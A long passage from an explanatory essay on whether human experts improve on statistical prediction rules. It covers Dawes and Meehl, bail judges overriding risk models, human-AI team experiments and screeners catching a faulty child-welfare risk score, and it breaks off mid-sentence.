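Weights matter so little because features that all point in the same direction give similar totals under many different weightings. If *x* and *y* are unrelated and have the same spread, the totals *x* + 2*y* and 2*x* + *y* still have a correlation of 0.8. Getting a direction wrong does far more damage. The asthma rule had the wrong direction for deciding treatment, which is what hospitals wanted to use it for. A doctor using Dawes's method would have set the direction from medical knowledge and counted asthma as a danger.

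In a 1976 study of bank lending, Robert Libby gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms, half of which had later gone bankrupt. On average the officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly. Dawes points out that one of the ratios, assets to liabilities, would alone have classified 80 per cent correctly, and that only nine officers did better. But the officers saw only the ratios. An officer who had met a firm's managers or walked round its factory might have learned something that wasn't in the accounts, and the experiment could not show whether that would have helped.

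Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for and turning what they see into usable measurements, but bad at combining those measurements in their heads. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, and rated nine features of each sample as well as the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients survived, but a formula whose only inputs were the doctors' nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly well.

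A formula can only combine what somebody has decided to measure, so people still have the important job of choosing what to measure, and in doing it they might repair an omission. Dawes and colleagues recommend that clinicians who think a formula lacks an important factor add it, even if it is as subjective as how much they like the person, and then check whether it improves the predictions. This advice does not help with a factor nobody has identified, because someone has to suspect that it matters before anyone can measure it.

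### Does the formula win by definition?

Recht argues that the formula's success follows almost entirely from the terms of the contest. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical entries on the bank's form, and 70 of them will repay. If predictions may depend only on what is on the form, anyone making them has to give all 100 applicants the same probability of repaying, *p*. One common way to mark such a prediction is the Brier score, which takes the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default) and squares it. Lower scores are better. The average for these 100 applicants is

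0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*² = 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)²

The average score is lowest when the prediction *p* is 0.7, the proportion of the group that repays. For a group in which a proportion *q* repays, the average score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², so the best prediction is always *q*. If the bank instead counts correct yes-or-no answers, the best prediction is whichever outcome is more common in the group. Other scoring rules may give different answers, but the best prediction always depends only on *q* and the rule. Nobody knows *q* for new applicants in advance, but if they resemble past applicants, the past repayment rate is a good estimate, and a statistical formula can calculate it. A loan officer with the same form can at most match the best prediction.

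In practice the officer will not give identical applicants identical predictions. Suppose she gives 50 of them a probability of 0.9 and the other 50 a probability of 0.5. If this split is unrelated to who repays, her average score is 0.25, which is worse than the formula's 0.21. But if 45 of the first 50 repay and only 25 of the second, she scores 0.17 and beats the formula. To do that reliably she must know something that is not on the form, which the terms of the contest forbid. Recht's derivation excludes by assumption any factor missing from the form, so it does not show that people fail to notice such factors.

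The experiments were less strict than the derivation. Grove and Meehl report that in most of the 136 studies the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, while the formula never had more than the clinicians. Sarbin's counsellors, who had interviewed every student, could use whatever they had noticed. The evidence against clinical judgement is stronger as a result, because the formulas did not win merely by definition. Most of these people could have used facts that the formula lacked, and on average they gained little from them. The extra information was mostly ordinary, though, such as interviews and questionnaires. If one student in 300 had just been diagnosed with a serious illness, a counsellor who learned of it would have improved one prediction in 300, and Grove and colleagues would have counted the result as a tie.

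Doctors with extra information about their patients have sometimes predicted better than a formula. Dawes and colleagues describe a 1989 study of seriously ill patients in which a specialist who had taken each patient's history and examined them in person predicted outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE II. In another study from that year, doctors who saw their patients made better diagnoses than a formula. Dawes and colleagues suspect that the doctors noticed useful signs that the formulas did not include, and that a better formula could include them. A later version, APACHE III, outperformed doctors at predicting which intensive care patients would survive to leave hospital. The doctors' advantage may therefore have been real but temporary, though it would still have mattered to patients treated before the formula improved.

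Other factors are unavailable to both the person and the formula. Whether a man on parole reoffends may depend on which old friends he meets in his first few days out of prison, and neither an interview nor a formula can reveal that when the board decides. Dawes and colleagues treat such influences as noise, however important they are. That is reasonable as long as the noise stays much the same from year to year. In the loan example, family help was a kind of noise until the pension fund collapsed, when it became the main reason for the defaults.

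Dawes and colleagues consider the objection that people adapt to a changing world and formulas don't. They answer that analysts can revise a formula as results come in, whereas few psychologists check how their patients are doing years later. Analysts can do this, but, as with the bank's retraining, they have to wait for new outcomes. Recht notes that some medical scores go unrevised for decades, although they become ineffective within years. He also thinks that if new cases are completely unlike past ones, clinicians and formulas are equally unable to predict them. None of this shows that people cope better in a changed world, but the comparisons provide much less evidence about changed conditions than about ordinary ones.

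Some clinicians said that they noticed things the formula missed. Meehl accepted that a human brain might be capable of "noticing the unusual", but wrote that once a clinician had made a definite prediction, "we can check up on him actuarially". If a clinician says that this patient is different, someone should count how often he has been right when he has said so before. If the formula has been right more often in those cases, his certainty is no reason to follow his prediction instead.

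It is fair to demand a track record from a loan officer who overrules the model every week. Someone who claims to sense an unidentified factor has no such record, so Meehl's test gives no reason to trust the claim, but it does not show that the claim is false.

### The broken leg

Meehl thought that people should sometimes overrule the formula. His 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, describes a sociologist who wants to predict whether a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. An equation based on the professor's age, academic subject and introversion score gives a probability of 90 per cent. If the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, any sensible sociologist would abandon the equation.

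The equation has no term for broken legs because they are rare. Nobody had one among the 500 cases the sociologist used to build it or the 250 he used to test it. He can still use the fact that a professor has a broken leg with confidence, and he does not need a sample of such professors to do so. He knows from ordinary life that many injuries, including a broken leg, make it hard to get about, and that many activities, including going to the cinema, require it.

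Clinicians liked the example because it seemed to license their exceptions. Meehl told it partly to show how unlike a broken leg most of those exceptions are. Suppose a therapist overrules a formula that predicts a patient will finish treatment, because she believes that his buried anger towards his father will make him leave. Meehl listed four features of the broken leg that a judgement like hers usually lacks:

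1. A broken leg is an objective fact that anyone can check with high accuracy. Two therapists might disagree about whether the patient is angry with his father at all.
2. Its connection with staying at home is almost perfect, and everybody knows this from a vast number of cases. The therapist may have seen a handful of patients whom she considers similar.
3. Its effect hardly depends on anything else. A broken leg keeps a shy chemist at home as surely as an outgoing historian, but anger might drive one patient out of treatment and keep another in it.
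4. The prediction needs no disputed theory. The therapist's prediction depends on a theory about buried anger that other psychologists may reject.

The loan applicant whose plant will close in June comes fairly close to this standard. The officer can telephone the employer to check, and losing a job makes default more likely under any theory of default. But a lost job leads to default less reliably than a broken leg leads to a missed film, and the outcome also depends on things like her savings and whether there are other jobs nearby. The officer has good reason to revise the 4 per cent figure, but less reason to be certain that the loan will fail. A vague unease about the same applicant would have none of the four features.

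Meehl's exception covers private information that everyone would recognise as decisive. An unidentified factor cannot meet that standard, because nobody yet knows that it affects the outcome, let alone how strongly. A hunch about such a factor might still be correct, but relying on it would need a different justification.

Meehl concluded that people will usually have to use their heads, because no formula exists. When there is a formula and its prediction differs from their own, he advised them to overrule it if the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom".

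### When overruling the formula pays

People who use both judgement and a formula still have to choose between them when the two disagree. Some clinicians said they didn't need to choose because they used both, but Grove and Meehl answer that a dental school cannot both admit and reject the same applicant. If the admissions committee sometimes overrules the formula, simple arithmetic shows how often it must be right in those cases to do better than the formula alone.

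Suppose a formula identifies 100 patients who each have a 75 per cent chance of benefiting from a treatment. If the hospital treats them all, it makes 75 right decisions. Now suppose a doctor refuses to treat ten of them. If seven of the ten would not have benefited, she has corrected seven mistakes and made three new ones, so the total rises to 79. If only three would not have benefited, the total falls to 71.

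In general, if she overrules the formula for *n* patients and a proportion *s* of them would have benefited, she corrects *n*(1 − *s*) decisions and spoils *ns*. The number of right decisions changes by

*n*(1 − *s*) − *ns* = *n*(1 − 2*s*)

Her exceptions help only when *s* is less than one half, that is, when most of the patients she picks would have failed.

The doctor who lowered the total of correct predictions to 71 did slightly better than chance at finding patients who would not benefit. If she had picked ten patients at random, she would have found two or three failures on average, and the total would have been about 70. But she was not accurate enough to justify overruling the formula. This may explain why clinicians can notice something relevant and still do worse than the formula when they act on it. A formula that included her impression as one feature among several could use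 this weak signal without automatically reversing the prediction.

The closer a formula's prediction is to certainty, the harder it is for a doctor to improve on it by making exceptions. When the formula gives patients a 75 per cent chance of success, a quarter of them will fail, so she must find a group that fails at least twice as often before her exceptions are right as often as they are wrong. At 95 per cent, the group must fail ten times as often as usual. At 55 per cent, it need fail only slightly more often. A broken leg easily justifies an exception because it changes a 90 per cent chance to almost zero, but few facts about a patient change the odds that much.

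So far every mistake has counted the same. Let *V* be the harm of treating someone in vain and *W* the harm of withholding a treatment that would have worked. Overruling the formula for *n* patients now prevents *n*(1 − *s*)*V* of harm and causes *nsW*, so it is worthwhile only when

*s* < *V* / (*V* + *W*)

If the treatment is a safe drug for a deadly disease, *W* might be four times *V*. The threshold is then 20 per cent, and the doctor should withhold the drug only from patients whose chance of benefiting is lower than that. If the treatment is a dangerous operation for a mild complaint, *V* might be four times *W*, and the threshold rises to 80 per cent. A 75 per cent chance of success is then too low to justify operating on anyone in the group unless the doctor knows something more about them. A doctor can refuse to operate on these patients without any special insight into them, because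 she has noticed that the hospital's rule weighs the harms wrongly. The remedy is to change the rule for everybody.

*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) examined studies in which doctors and statistical rules had diagnosed the same patients. It concluded that their results probably differed because they required different amounts of evidence before diagnosing a disease, which is easy to mistake for a difference in skill. A doctor who requires less evidence will miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms. The better method therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as in the treatment example. This qualifies the older counts of wins and losses, because a doctor can make more mistakes than a rule overall but fewer fatal ones.

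Researchers have also tested people who know what the formula recommends and may depart from it. In an experiment by Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen, people had to say which of several baseball players had won an annual award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team had finished highest won 70 per cent of the time. Anyone who always followed this rule would have got 14 answers right. People with a lot of baseball knowledge and people with little both averaged fewer than 14, and the knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule less often. An earlier study of psychologists who had a simple rule for diagnosing psychosis gave a similar result. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tried this in only a few settings, and a baseball quiz is weak evidence about decisions in a hospital.

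Dawes carried out a more realistic test on his own colleagues at the University of Oregon. The psychology department had decided to reject graduate applicants automatically if their grades and test scores fell below a set level, and he told the admissions committee that it would see only those who had passed. He then secretly included any rejected applicant who seemed to have a special strength that the numbers did not reflect. None of his colleagues noticed, and none rated any of these applicants highly enough for admission. The strengths were real but not rare enough to justify an exception, because for every applicant below the line who had one, there was another above it with a comparable strength.

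In a 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula do so too often, and reverse more of its correct predictions than its wrong ones. They thought clinicians might gain an advantage by overruling it more sparingly, but nobody had yet studied the idea properly.

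## Do experts who overrule algorithms add knowledge or error?

In 1989 the advice to overrule a formula only rarely was mostly untested, but American courts have since produced many cases to test it on. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In many courts the judge first sees a risk score from a statistical model, often with a recommendation, and can override it. Economists have used court records to compare judges' decisions with the model's, and found that most judges do worse than the model when they override it, though a few do better.

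Bail is a good test because the judge only has to predict what the defendant will do if released. By law, the judge must ignore guilt and punishment at this stage. At sentencing, a judge may also consider remorse, retribution and deterrence, so a judge who departs from a risk score may be pursuing a different aim rather than making a mistake.

### The outcome nobody sees

Court records show whether a released defendant came to court, and researchers know he couldn't have missed his court date if he had been jailed. But nobody can know whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released. The bank had the same problem with the 480 applicants its officers wrongly turned away.

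A judge's private information can make a model look better than it is if researchers assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), and their 2017 working paper illustrates the problem with an example about gang tattoos. Suppose 100 young men have identical records, but the judge can see that 20 of them have a gang tattoo. She jails those 20 and releases the rest, and eight of the 80 she releases miss their court date. A researcher who sees only the records would assume that 10 per cent of the jailed men, or two of them, would have missed theirs too. If the tattoo does predict missed court dates, the true number might be 12. The researcher would then expect ten missed court dates from a model that released all 100 men, when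 there would really be 20.

Researchers can get round this by using the way courts assign cases. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so over thousands of cases a strict judge and a lenient one see much the same mix of defendants. Suppose the lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and the strict judge releases 80. A researcher can take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the ten that the model rated riskiest. The lenient judge released the other 80 too, so there is a record of whether they missed court. If fewer of them did so than of the strict judge's 80, the model was better than the strict judge at choosing the extra ten people to jail.

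This comparison would be unfair if lenient judges were unusually good at spotting dangerous people from private information, because it would credit the model with their skill. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by fitting a model only to people released by the most lenient judges, then using it to predict the behaviour of people released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had this skill, the predicted risks would have been too low, but they were about right.

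### A model that imitates the judges

The New York data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. The model mainly used the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so "crime" in the paper's New York results mostly means missed court dates.

The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had ranked defendants as the model did, all the extra people they jailed would have come from the riskiest 12 per cent. Only a third did, and the rest came from across the range of risk. Jailing these extra people cut missed court dates by 9.9 per cent compared with the most lenient judges. Jailing the same number by risk score would have cut them by 20.1 per cent.

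Judges also released many people whom the model rated as very risky. They released nearly half of the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those released failed to appear. Judges' decisions were least consistent in this high-risk group, although one might have expected middling cases to be harder.

Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a court that released people strictly in order of predicted risk. It could have had 24.7 per cent less crime with the same number of people in jail, or jailed 41.9 per cent fewer people with no more crime. The result depends on what jailed people would have done if released, so the researchers also tested the assumption least favourable to the model, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. More than half the reduction in crime remained, and a little under half the reduction in jailing. Private information such as a gang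 tattoo could therefore account for part of the model's advantage, but not all of it.

The simulated court also had 13 per cent fewer arrests for murder, rape and robbery, even though its model was fitted only to missed court dates. This counts against the possibility that the judges were trying to prevent violence instead and were good at it. The model still reduced crime by almost as much when the researchers prevented it from jailing more black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had.

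Kleinberg and colleagues built a second model to find out what judges do with private information. This model, which they called the predicted judge, predicted the judge's decision instead of the defendant's behaviour. It used only recorded facts to estimate how likely judges were to release a given defendant. A real judge has the same facts and also sees the defendant's clothes and manner. If these impressions are useful on balance, real judges should do better than the predicted judge.

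With the same number of extra people in jail, the predicted judge would have cut missed court dates by 13.4 per cent, while the second group of judges cut them by 9.9 per cent. The predicted judge achieved roughly half the improvement available from the model of defendants' behaviour, although it had no information about how defendants behaved.

An imitation of a judge can beat the judge because it keeps her general policy and drops the variation around it. Suppose she usually releases people with a certain record but jails some of them when she is in a bad mood or they look untidy. The imitation treats them all alike, which also means dropping any good reasons she had for treating them differently. Since the imitation did better than the judges overall, Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that the unrecorded influences on judges were mostly noise, meaning variation unrelated to what the defendant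 would do.

The predicted judge could have had an unfair advantage, because a model fitted to many judges may average out their individual quirks. The researchers therefore modelled individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases, and these separate models also outperformed the real judges. The same pattern appeared in a national set of 151,461 felony cases from 40 large urban counties.

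Like the bank's loan officers, judges may sometimes know something important and still do worse overall. They may also differ considerably from one another. Courthouse News reported a more cautious estimate by Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. The estimate does not show how the other judges perform.

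### Sixty-two judges who could overrule the model

The New York judges had a six-item checklist but not the researchers' model, so the study could not show what happens when a judge sees a good prediction and rejects it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a large mid-Atlantic city where judges did this. It covers 37,855 cases divided among 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020, and defines misconduct as missing a court date or being arrested for a new offence before the case ended.

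The judges received a report that scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended jail for the 16 per cent of defendants who had the highest score for a new arrest, and release for the rest. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to jail, far more than Meehl would have allowed.

A judge may override the model only because she wants fewer people in jail, even if she agrees with it about who is riskiest. Angelova and colleagues separated skill from leniency by comparing each judge with the model at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

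To make that estimate, the researchers needed to know how everyone below a given score would behave if released, including people who had gone to jail. If a judge had released all of them, their misconduct rate would have given the answer, because each judge received a typical mix of defendants. Most judges jailed some of them, but the trend across judges indicates what would happen if all were released. Suppose one judge releases 80 per cent of low-scoring defendants and 12 per cent of those released commit misconduct, while another releases 90 per cent and the figure is 13 per cent. A straight line through these two points reaches 14 per cent when everyone is released. The researchers drew such lines using all 62 judges, and did this for a range of scores. Their results changed little when they used curves instead of straight lines, or replaced part of the estimate with best and worst cases.

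Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the model, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than they would have done by releasing the same proportion of defendants at random. Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90 per cent figure in the abstract of the version later accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*, and still describe most judges' overrides as no better than random.

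It is much safer to say that most judges did worse than the model than to say that most did worse than a lottery. The researchers estimated that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would commit misconduct if the court released everyone, which is also the rate to expect if it chose whom to release by lottery. Among the defendants whom judges actually released, the rate was 15.9 per cent, but the 14.7 per cent estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the gap could be largely due to chance. The estimate that 69 per cent of judges did worse than a lottery has a standard error of 14 points, so anything from about 42 to 97 per cent is plausible. The estimate that 90 per cent did worse than the model has a standard error of six points.

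The remaining 10 per cent of judges, or about six of the 62, did better than the model. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the differences between judges. When Angelova and colleagues divided each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64, after allowing for chance variation. Even so, most judges had too few cases for anyone to be sure which of them were good.

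### What the better judges attended to

Angelova and colleagues classed a judge as high-skill if the estimated probability that she did worse than the model was below 90 per cent, and as low-skill otherwise. This definition is generous, so the high-skill group probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the model. Even so, the group's decisions led to 1.5 percentage points less misconduct overall than the model's would have, while the low-skill group's led to 3.5 points more.

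The two groups overrode the model about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and recorded histories, but they differed in how they used private information. When the researchers built imitations of both groups from the model's features, the high-skill judges did better than their imitation and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. This refines the New York result by suggesting that the same extra information improved some judges' decisions and worsened others'.

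Some of that information was in the report but not in the model. Low-skill judges were more inclined than high-skill judges to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact does much to predict misconduct. They were also more willing to release people when an official had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, even though these notes helped predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug or alcohol problems and money, and less to race.

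Some judges had a more dramatic kind of private information: they had heard a shocking case, in which someone out on bail was arrested for murder or another very serious violent crime. Usually a different judge had released that person. Over the next four shifts, the judge's release rate for other defendants fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points. Low-skill judges accounted for this fall, while high-skill judges hardly changed. The model rated most of the extra people jailed as low risk. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. By the fourth shift, rates were back to normal.

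A terrible crime by one released defendant is very little evidence about the next, who has no connection with it, because such crimes are so rare. These judges probably felt they had learned something that the model's score didn't reflect, since the case was vivid evidence that a released defendant can do great harm. Misconduct among released defendants barely fell after these cases, though that estimate is imprecise.

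High-skill judges may also have owed part of their success to setting release conditions that prevented misconduct, as well as to predicting it. They were less likely to demand money for release and more likely to require supervision, addiction treatment or no contact with the victim. The model only recommended release or jail, and comparing misconduct rates can't separate skill at predicting misconduct from skill at preventing it.

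The good judges are hard to identify from their backgrounds. Years of experience, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor made no detectable difference, though former police officers were less likely than others to be in the high-skill group. A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the model would therefore have to choose them by their results, much as Meehl proposed for clinicians.

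### Hiring, medicine and college admissions

Angelova and colleagues summarise similar findings from other fields. In a 2018 study of hiring, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found that managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse recruits. If these managers had made exceptions because they were good at spotting talent, their recruits should have been better.

In 2021, Jason Abaluck and colleagues studied guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Measurable differences in how much patients stood to benefit did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines, and many doctors chose no better than at random. A doctor may have had a good reason that no record captured, but if such reasons were common, they would probably show up in the results.

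Other evidence suggests that departing from a guideline isn't always a mistake. A 2022 study by Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines. Angelova and colleagues suggest that this may be because they know more, but the study does not show that doctors' families were healthier as a result.

Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that showing radiologists an algorithm's predictions did not make them more likely to decide correctly on average, unless they also received contextual information about the case. So even a good prediction may not help an expert who knows little else about the patient.

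*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment testing whether college admissions officers change their decisions at all when an algorithm's score changes. The researchers worked with a selective American university on 19,545 applications. They built two models that were about equally accurate but used slightly different years of past data. Each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10, and their scores differed for 73 per cent of applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

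When officers saw the higher of the two scores, an applicant's chance of admission rose by 0.42 percentage points, too little to distinguish from random variation. Lee and colleagues conclude that arbitrary differences between models largely did not affect the officers' decisions. The experiment makes a large effect unlikely, but its margin of error allows for one of up to about one percentage point. Only about 4 per cent of these applicants were admitted, so an effect of that size would raise their chances by about a quarter.

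It also does not show that the officers were right. The models used the university's past decisions to predict whether it would admit someone, and selective admissions have no agreed correct answer against which to judge those decisions. Officers who are not influenced by a score will avoid its errors but also miss any useful information it contains.

Other studies that Lee and colleagues review show people using discretion for aims that a risk score leaves out. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia gave young offenders lighter sentences despite their high risk scores. Many people think the young deserve leniency, though someone who counted only reoffending would call these sentences errors. Discretion can also serve worse aims. Alex Albright found that judges in Kentucky replaced recommended bail terms with harsher ones more often for black defendants than for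 comparable white defendants.

### When people and AI do better together

Researchers have run many more experiments on people who receive advice from AI. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together, giving 370 results in total. In over 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

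To compare tasks with different scoring, the researchers divided each difference in average performance by the usual spread of scores. On this scale, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, a fairly large improvement, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. For example, if a person gets 60 per cent of answers right and the AI gets 80 per cent, a combined score of 75 per cent is much better than the person's score but worse than the AI's.

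Combinations beat both parties when people were better than the AI to begin with. The gain over the better party was then 0.46. When the AI was better, involving a person led to a loss of 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

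Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI has got it wrong, while people who are bad at it reject good advice as well as bad. This fits the bail results, where most judges did worse than the model and their overrides made decisions worse. It also creates a problem for anyone who wants a human check on a very accurate system, because fewer people will be good enough at the task to improve on the system as it gets better.

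The kind of task mattered too. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two working alone. On tasks such as writing or making images, the combinations did slightly better on average, but there were only 34 such results and the gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence level made no significant difference.

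The experiments behind these averages had very different results, and many of the participants were students or people recruited online, who may not resemble doctors or judges. The comparison is also demanding because it assumes that an organisation already knows whether its staff or its AI system is better at the task. An organisation that doesn't know may prefer a combination that is never the worst option. Only three of the experiments assigned some parts of the task to people and others to the AI in advance.

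### Why a rare rescue would hardly show

All the studies that found overrides harmful measured something that happens often and leaves a record, such as a missed court date or a poor recruit. The case for human judgement in high-stakes decisions depends partly on rare events in which one person's intervention prevents a disaster. Suppose that in one case out of 50,000 a judge notices something that no model includes and prevents a massacre by jailing a man. The bail study's 37,855 cases would have a nearly even chance of containing no such event. If they did contain one, nobody could identify it, because the massacre would never have happened. It would count as one instance of misconduct avoided, and the 2.4-point average would barely change.

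The studies partly measure serious harm. Angelova and colleagues found much the same pattern when they counted only violent crime, and again when they weighted offences by their cost to society. However, they used the lowest available cost for each type of offence, so a murder counted the same as an assault. This avoids exaggerating the cost of the judges' errors, but it also leaves out most of the value of preventing a murder.

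By the lower of the two estimates, the judges' overrides cost society about $2.8 million a year. Preventing one disaster every ten years would offset this if the disaster would have cost more than $28 million. Nobody knows whether judges prevent such disasters that often. They may also cause some, since they released about half the people whom the model recommended jailing. In New York, where murder, rape and robbery were common enough to measure, a model fitted to those crimes could have cut them by more than half without jailing more people. This makes it harder to argue that judges accept more small errors to prevent the worst crimes, although crimes that occur hundreds of times a year are still very different from a unique disaster.

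The studies also cover mostly stable conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted their model to New York cases up to 2012 and tested it on the first five months of 2013, and its advantage over the judges was at least as large as before. A few ordinary months are a weak test of performance after a distribution shift. Angelova and colleagues' data end in March 2020, when the pandemic ended in-person interviews with defendants and the city stopped using the model. So their results leave out the period when the past cases behind the model were least likely to represent new ones.

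## Do people notice when the model itself has gone wrong?

The model that the bail judges overrode was working as its designers intended. The argument for human judgement depends more on whether people can notice a fault in a model when nobody has told them about it. If they can't, legal duties to keep a person in charge of an automated system are of little use. A child-protection office in Pennsylvania tested this ability by accident when its model showed staff wrong risk scores for more than two years. The staff often made good decisions anyway, because they could look at the correct records. Doctors who received wrong advice from AI in experiments did less well.

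### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, call screeners at a child abuse and neglect hotline decide whether to send a social worker to investigate each report. In August 2016 the county gave its screeners a statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each report from 1 to 20. The model uses public records about the family, including earlier child-welfare reports and criminal cases, to predict whether a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the score for risk of removal reached 18, the screen showed a flag, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

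A technical fault made some database queries return zero when the true figure was higher, so a parent with several earlier reports could be entered in the model as having none. Most of the resulting scores were close to correct, but some were far too low and a few were too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw for 11,802 reports with the corrected scores, which are those the model would have given with the right data.

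Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the screeners investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose corrected score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest. If they had simply obeyed the displayed score, they would have investigated the same proportion of cases at each score, whether or not it was correct. The extra investigations seem to have been justified. Social workers who visited the families with higher corrected scores decided that more than half needed services, compared with 15 per cent of the other families they visited.

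The screeners were less successful when the model overstated the risk. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports overall, 66 per cent of all flagged cases and 57 per cent of the cases flagged by mistake. This suggests they had some ability to spot wrong flags, but they still followed most of them. At lower scores, overstating the risk made little difference to their decisions.

The difference matters because automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as airline pilots have done when they relied on automatic alerts instead of watching their instruments. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. A hotline screener would make the first kind by leaving a child in danger because the score was low, and the second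 by investigating a harmless family because the score was high. The screeners avoided many errors of omission, but the evidence that they avoided errors of commission is much weaker.

### Did the screeners notice the fault?

Screeners who ignored the score would also have investigated more of the cases that it underestimated, since those families really were at higher risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that staff did use the tool. After its introduction, screeners investigated 71 per cent of the cases that deserved a flag, up from 58 per cent, while the overall investigation rate hardly changed. But they investigated these cases about equally often whatever score the screen displayed, which is odd if the score persuaded them. Perhaps the tool made screeners pay more attention to family history in general.

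*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that the screeners did not know about it. They still made up for many of the wrong scores, which was good for the children concerned. But a model with an undetected fault goes on producing wrong scores, and staff at the next office to use it might check less.

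The screeners could make up for the wrong scores because they had listened to the caller, whose report the model did not use, and could open the county's database, which still held the correct figures. A call took 25 to 35 minutes, and screeners saw the score only after entering everything they had learned. Many had done the job for years without a score. The tool did not display the facts behind its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that displaying them might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged screeners from checking the original records.

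Families with long histories were probably more likely to get a score that was too low, because a query can wrongly return zero only if there was something to count. This complicates the comparison, so in a later, longer version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared cases with the same corrected score and similar allegations. The odds of an investigation were still about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. If screeners investigated half of the correctly scored cases, they would investigate about 63 per cent of comparable underestimated ones. Investigated families in the underestimated group were also more likely to need services or have an old case reopened. This suggests that they were in more danger than even the corrected score indicated, and that the screeners recognised it.

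The longer analysis is less reassuring about mistaken flags. Screeners tended to investigate mistakenly flagged cases more often than similar cases without a flag, and those investigations less often led to anything. There were only 41 such cases, too few to prove automation bias. If the pattern is real, requiring a supervisor's approval may have contributed, because it made disagreeing with the model more trouble than agreeing.

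Cheng and Chouldechova found no sign that experienced screeners were better at correcting a wrong score. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked on the hotline before and after the tool arrived, with 16 who started afterwards and 49 temporary staff. For cases without a flag, all three groups were 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct. The newer permanent staff followed the score slightly more closely overall, but were not noticeably worse at correcting it. This suggests that access to the correct records mattered more than long practice, although the study could not test the effect of the records directly.

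Cheng and Chouldechova also found that screeners hardly adjusted for scores that were too high. They suggest that staff may worry more about missing an abused child than about opening an unnecessary investigation. It may also be easier to notice a record of three earlier reports than to notice that nothing in a file justifies a high score.

### Explaining a surprising score away

Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, mostly kept to their own view, like the college admissions officers, who hardly changed their decisions when an algorithm's score changed. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 recorded meetings at which the county's child-protection teams decided which reports to investigate. The meetings covered 207 reports. For a random selection of these, the team could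 look at a risk score from 1 to 20 after reaching an initial view.

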